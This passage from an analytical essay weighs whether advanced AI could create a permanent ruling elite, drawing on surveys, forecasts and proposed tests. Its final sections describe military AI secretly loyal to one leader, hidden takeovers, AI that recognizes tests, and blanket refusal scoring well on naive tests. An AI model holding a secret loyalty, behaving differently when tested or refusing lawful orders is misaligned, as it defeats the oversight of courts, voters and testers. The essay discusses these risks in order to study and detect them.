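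Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of AI ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to disagree when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. AI may have become more useful in the meantime, but his remark, unlike the October report, included no measurements.

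In October, OpenAI's agents working without human help completed 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to company figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. So the agents succeeded about half the time on real tasks roughly a tenth as long as the longest ones in METR's tests. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such real-world results and popular forecasts is growing, though both of OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months.

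Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this evidence. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives within about a year of AI that can replace the best programmers. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong, progress could hit a bottleneck, or people could stop it. Naam thinks real-world data suggest much slower progress.

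A simple calculation shows why the speed of research matters so much. Suppose that when AGI arrives, superintelligence is still 20 years away at the 2024 pace of research, though nobody knows the true figure.

- If research runs at twice the 2024 pace, superintelligence takes 10 years.
- If the pace starts at twice the 2024 level and doubles every year, researchers make 2 years of progress in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. They reach superintelligence about five months into the fourth year.
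- If research gets so much harder that the pace falls to 40% of the 2024 level, it takes 50 years.

AGI systems could do research themselves and could far outnumber human scientists, so research would probably speed up at first. A 50-year gap between AGI and superintelligence therefore seems unlikely unless superintelligence is extremely hard to build or someone holds it back. Amodei has said that people may want limits on AI that builds its successors, which could lengthen the gap.

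### Gaps of 2, 10 and 50 years

The table shows how likely a regime would be to last until superintelligence, using the same yearly risks of falling as before.

| Time from AGI to superintelligence | Chance of lasting that long at 2% risk a year | Chance at 0.1% risk a year | How far inheritance would have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 96% | 99.8% | Nearly all the founders are still alive |
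| 10 years | 82% | 99% | A few heirs have taken over |
| 50 years | 36% | 95% | Grandchildren are taking over, unless medicine has stopped aging |

If superintelligence arrived only two years after an elite took power, almost any regime would last until then. The elite might not even have time to replace its human soldiers. Its future would depend almost entirely on whether it controlled the superintelligence.

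An elite could automate an army and rewrite a constitution within ten years, and doing both could cause lasting damage. But most of its members would still be the people who first gained power, so it would be an oligarchy and not yet a dynasty.

With a gap of 50 years, the elite could rule for two generations and then fall to superintelligence, as the claim says. But an elite that expected this would try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. If the elite had foreign rivals, they would have good reason to build it anyway, and the gap would probably be much shorter than 50 years. If the elite had no rivals and could stop everyone else for 50 years, it could probably keep stopping them, and superintelligence might never arrive.

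## What experts expect and what observations would test the claim

The main surveys of 2025 and 2026 covered questions related to a permanent elite, such as how much harm concentrated power could do by 2030 and who will gain influence by 2035, but they did not cover whether AI would create one.

### How experts rate concentrated power

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. One risk was "power centralization", in which AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially those with access to powerful AI systems, and makes society less equal.

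Experts rated the expected severity of this risk at 3.47 out of 5, the fourth-highest rating, though the top five were almost tied. On average, they gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, and an 11% chance if they took practical, affordable ones. When naming the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% of the experts included this one. They named only weapons and cyberattacks more often.

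The 18% figure covers much more than a permanent elite. The study's examples of catastrophe included both "authoritarian lock-in" and a financial loss of more than $100 billion. An expert who expected AI monopolies to overcharge customers by that much could have given a high number without expecting a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in may be far worse than the other harms at the same level of their scale.

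The study asked experts to rate the severity of a risk only if they had expertise in it, and just 80 claimed expertise in this one. Those 80 may have been unusually worried about it, since people who study a danger often consider it more likely than skilled forecasters do.

Waiting until 2030 will not settle who was right, either. Suppose an observer is equally inclined to believe an expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe by then at 18% and a skeptic who puts it at 2%. If no catastrophe happens, the observer's confidence in the expert should fall only from 50% to 46%, because both thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

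### Who experts think will gain influence

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and those of partner institutes between April and June 2026. It received 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Almost 70% of respondents expected the leading AI labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035 (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

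CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked only which type of nonstate actor would gain the most leverage from AI. The choices were AI labs and large technology firms, armed groups, civil society, criminal networks, or a written answer. Someone who chose AI labs and technology firms could still expect governments to control them. In another question, 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage relative to states, but that question included militias and criminals as well as companies.

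In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that respondents disagreed about whether control of the best AI would stay concentrated. On a scale from two or three developers of leading systems to dozens, 46% leaned toward concentration and 54% toward wide distribution, with only 10% near the middle. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those 65 and older. Most respondents were based in North America, and many were over 65, so a younger or more international group might have answered differently.

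### What the public thinks

In July 2026, YouGov polled 1,275 American adults for the Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies and would benefit from action against their larger competitors. Seventy-one percent thought large tech companies had too much power and 2% thought they had too little, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*. Sixty-eight percent wanted state and federal agencies to use existing antitrust laws against technology companies, and 3% opposed this. Ninety percent were concerned about how large corporations collect and use their personal data.

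The poll shows public support for limiting the companies' power, but not that voters could get their way. Nearly half of respondents did not trust any institution, including Congress, to manage AI, so some people who dislike the companies' power may not want to give it to the government.

### Forecasts of wealth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about the American economy, including the share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households. That share was 71.2% in 2023 and had stayed between 62.7% and 73.2% since the 1980s.

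The study described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. It counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, so the scenario comes close to AGI. Economists gave it a 14% chance. If it happened, they expected the richest 10% of households to own 80% of the wealth by 2050, up from about 71%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in a summary that the richest tenth last owned that much in 1939.

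A rise to 80% would be large, but it would not show that an elite had formed. The richest tenth includes more than ten million households, and the forecast does not cover whether the same families would stay in it. American voters also kept the power to tax the rich after 1939, and wealth became less concentrated.

The economists' forecast for work conflicts with the premise about inheritance (3). Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, they expected 55% of adults to have or seek a job in 2050, compared with 62.6% in early 2025. They were very uncertain, though, and together put the chance of a figure below 45% at about 14%. Many expected businesses to adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity and personal computers.

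Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Rapid progress in AI would therefore not settle the dispute by itself.

### How accurate AI forecasts have been

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Skilled forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

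| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics? | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| What will AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026? | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September |
| When will AI complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time? | End of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
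| How much will OpenAI and Anthropic together earn per year by the end of 2026? | $90 billion (skilled forecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Will AI have large effects on total output and employment by now? | No (most forecasters) | No |

Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results on several tests. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But forecasters expected 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and the best result was 82%.

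These results are a good reason to expect AI abilities to arrive sooner than most experts predict, so the economists' 14% for the rapid scenario may be too low. They are a weaker reason to distrust economists about jobs and wealth, since forecasters were right that the economy as a whole would change little at first. Todd's comparison contains no forecasts about who would hold power. Faster progress could help either the leading companies pull ahead or their followers catch up.

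### A test for each premise

Testing the premises against observations would be more useful than gathering more opinions about the conclusion. The cutoffs in this table are judgment calls, so people who accept the claim and people who doubt it should agree on them before the results come in.

| Premise | What to measure | What would support it | What would count against it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
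| 1. Data gives a lasting advantage | How long a newcomer with similar compute takes to match the best models without a leader's data | More than three years | Less than one year | 1–3 years |
| 2. Control of AI stays concentrated | The gap between open-weight and closed models on secret tests, and the leaders' share of compute | The gap in ability keeps growing, and the same one or two companies stay ahead | New companies keep catching up with the leaders | 2–5 years |
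| 3. Income follows ownership and passes to heirs | Labor's share of income, workers' total pay after inflation, and turnover among the richest families | Pay falls while output grows, and few new families become rich | Pay keeps rising in the industries that automate most | 5–10 years for pay, 30 or more for inheritance |
| 4. People nobody needs lose political power | How often legislatures pass, and regulators enforce, popular laws that AI companies oppose | This happens less often as governments depend less on taxing wages | It happens as often as with other industries, even after wages have fallen | 2–10 years for early signs |
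| 5. The usual ways of removing an elite stop working | How often government AI refuses unlawful orders and carries out lawful ones against its own commanders | It keeps obeying people whom a court or an election has removed | It obeys courts and election results in surprise tests by outsiders | Tests could begin now, but proof might come only in a crisis |
| 6. Only superintelligence would end the elite's rule | What brings down an elite that has automated its army, and whether more capable AI is harder to control | The elite survives everything else, then loses control of its AI | Voters, rivals or heirs end its rule first, or it commands a superintelligence | Not until such an elite exists |

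The test for data (1) works only if the newcomer has about as much compute as the leaders. The Swiss model Apertus, for example, uses public training data, but its developers' shortage of chips could alone explain why it lags behind the best models. The newcomer would also have to avoid training on answers from a leader's model, which is difficult now that so much text on the web comes from chatbots.

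For control of AI systems (2), the gap between open and closed models, currently several months, can shrink while power becomes more concentrated elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures concentration in every layer of the AI supply chain on the same index and finds that it rises from the models back toward their raw materials, where a single country may refine nearly all of a mineral. If many companies had equally good models but depended on one supplier of chips or minerals, that supplier could still decide who was able to run them.

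Evidence against concentration would be only partly good news, because powerful AI may be harder to monitor and govern when it spreads widely, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

Labor's share of income, already at a record low in the United States, can be misleading on its own. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic's research institute, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labor's share falls from 60% to about 45%, but the economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that workers as a group would earn about as much as they would without AI, because 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60. Owners of capital would receive all of the extra income.

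Political power (4) is hard to measure because popular bills often fail for ordinary reasons, such as a divided legislature. A fair test would compare AI companies with other rich industries. If Congress regulated drug companies and banks over their objections but never regulated AI companies over theirs, this would be some evidence that AI companies had unusual power. The strongest test would be possible only once governments no longer depended on taxes from people's work.

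### Why the fifth premise is hardest to test in time

Suppose two countries have replaced most of their soldiers with robots. In one, the robots obey whoever lawfully holds office, while in the other they secretly obey the current president personally. As long as both presidents keep winning elections, the countries look the same. The difference appears only when a president loses and refuses to leave, and by then the citizens of the second country have no army that could remove him.

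A long period without challenges would be just as hard to interpret, because people may be satisfied with their rulers or may know that resistance is hopeless.

The change could also come suddenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could make its dominance permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet. A hidden takeover of military AI might not affect the gap between models, labor's share of income or the number of laws passed, so the other tests could all look reassuring until a coup took place.

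To help estimate how much protection human soldiers provide against a permanent elite, researchers could study several hundred uprisings and attempted coups and record why each ruler fell or survived. Automating an army would remove a major danger to rulers if most of those who fell did so because soldiers refused orders, but it would matter less if most lost wars or quarreled with their allies.

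Researchers could also extend the study of facial recognition in China, which found that the technology made protests less likely. If the theory about why elites share power is right, cities that bought more of the technology should later have offered residents fewer concessions, such as higher pensions or compensation for seized land. Checking this would test whether rulers give people less when they have less reason to fear them, and it could be done long before any army is fully automated.

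Laboratory tests can directly measure some of what matters. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much AI models help users who want to shift power. It also tests whether the models' answers depend on the user's language and nationality, whether the user is a person or an AI agent, and who the request would affect. Commercial models have company rules against helping people seize power illegitimately, but an army might order a version without those rules, so testers would need access to the version the army uses.

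A better test than counting refusals would give an AI the same order twice, for example to arrest a minister, once with a valid court warrant and once from a president whom voters had just removed. The AI should obey the first time and refuse the second. If the test only counted refusals, an AI that refused every order would get a perfect score.

Proving that failures are rare would take many such tests. If an AI passes all n independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it obeys an unlawful order less than once in 10,000 times, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even that would prove little if the AI could recognize the tests, or if it had a secret loyalty that only one person's orders would trigger.

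A legislature could decide in advance which test results would stop an army from replacing more soldiers with AI. It could also count a refusal to allow outside testers as a failed test, since a commander who wanted the AI to serve him personally would have good reason to keep them out.
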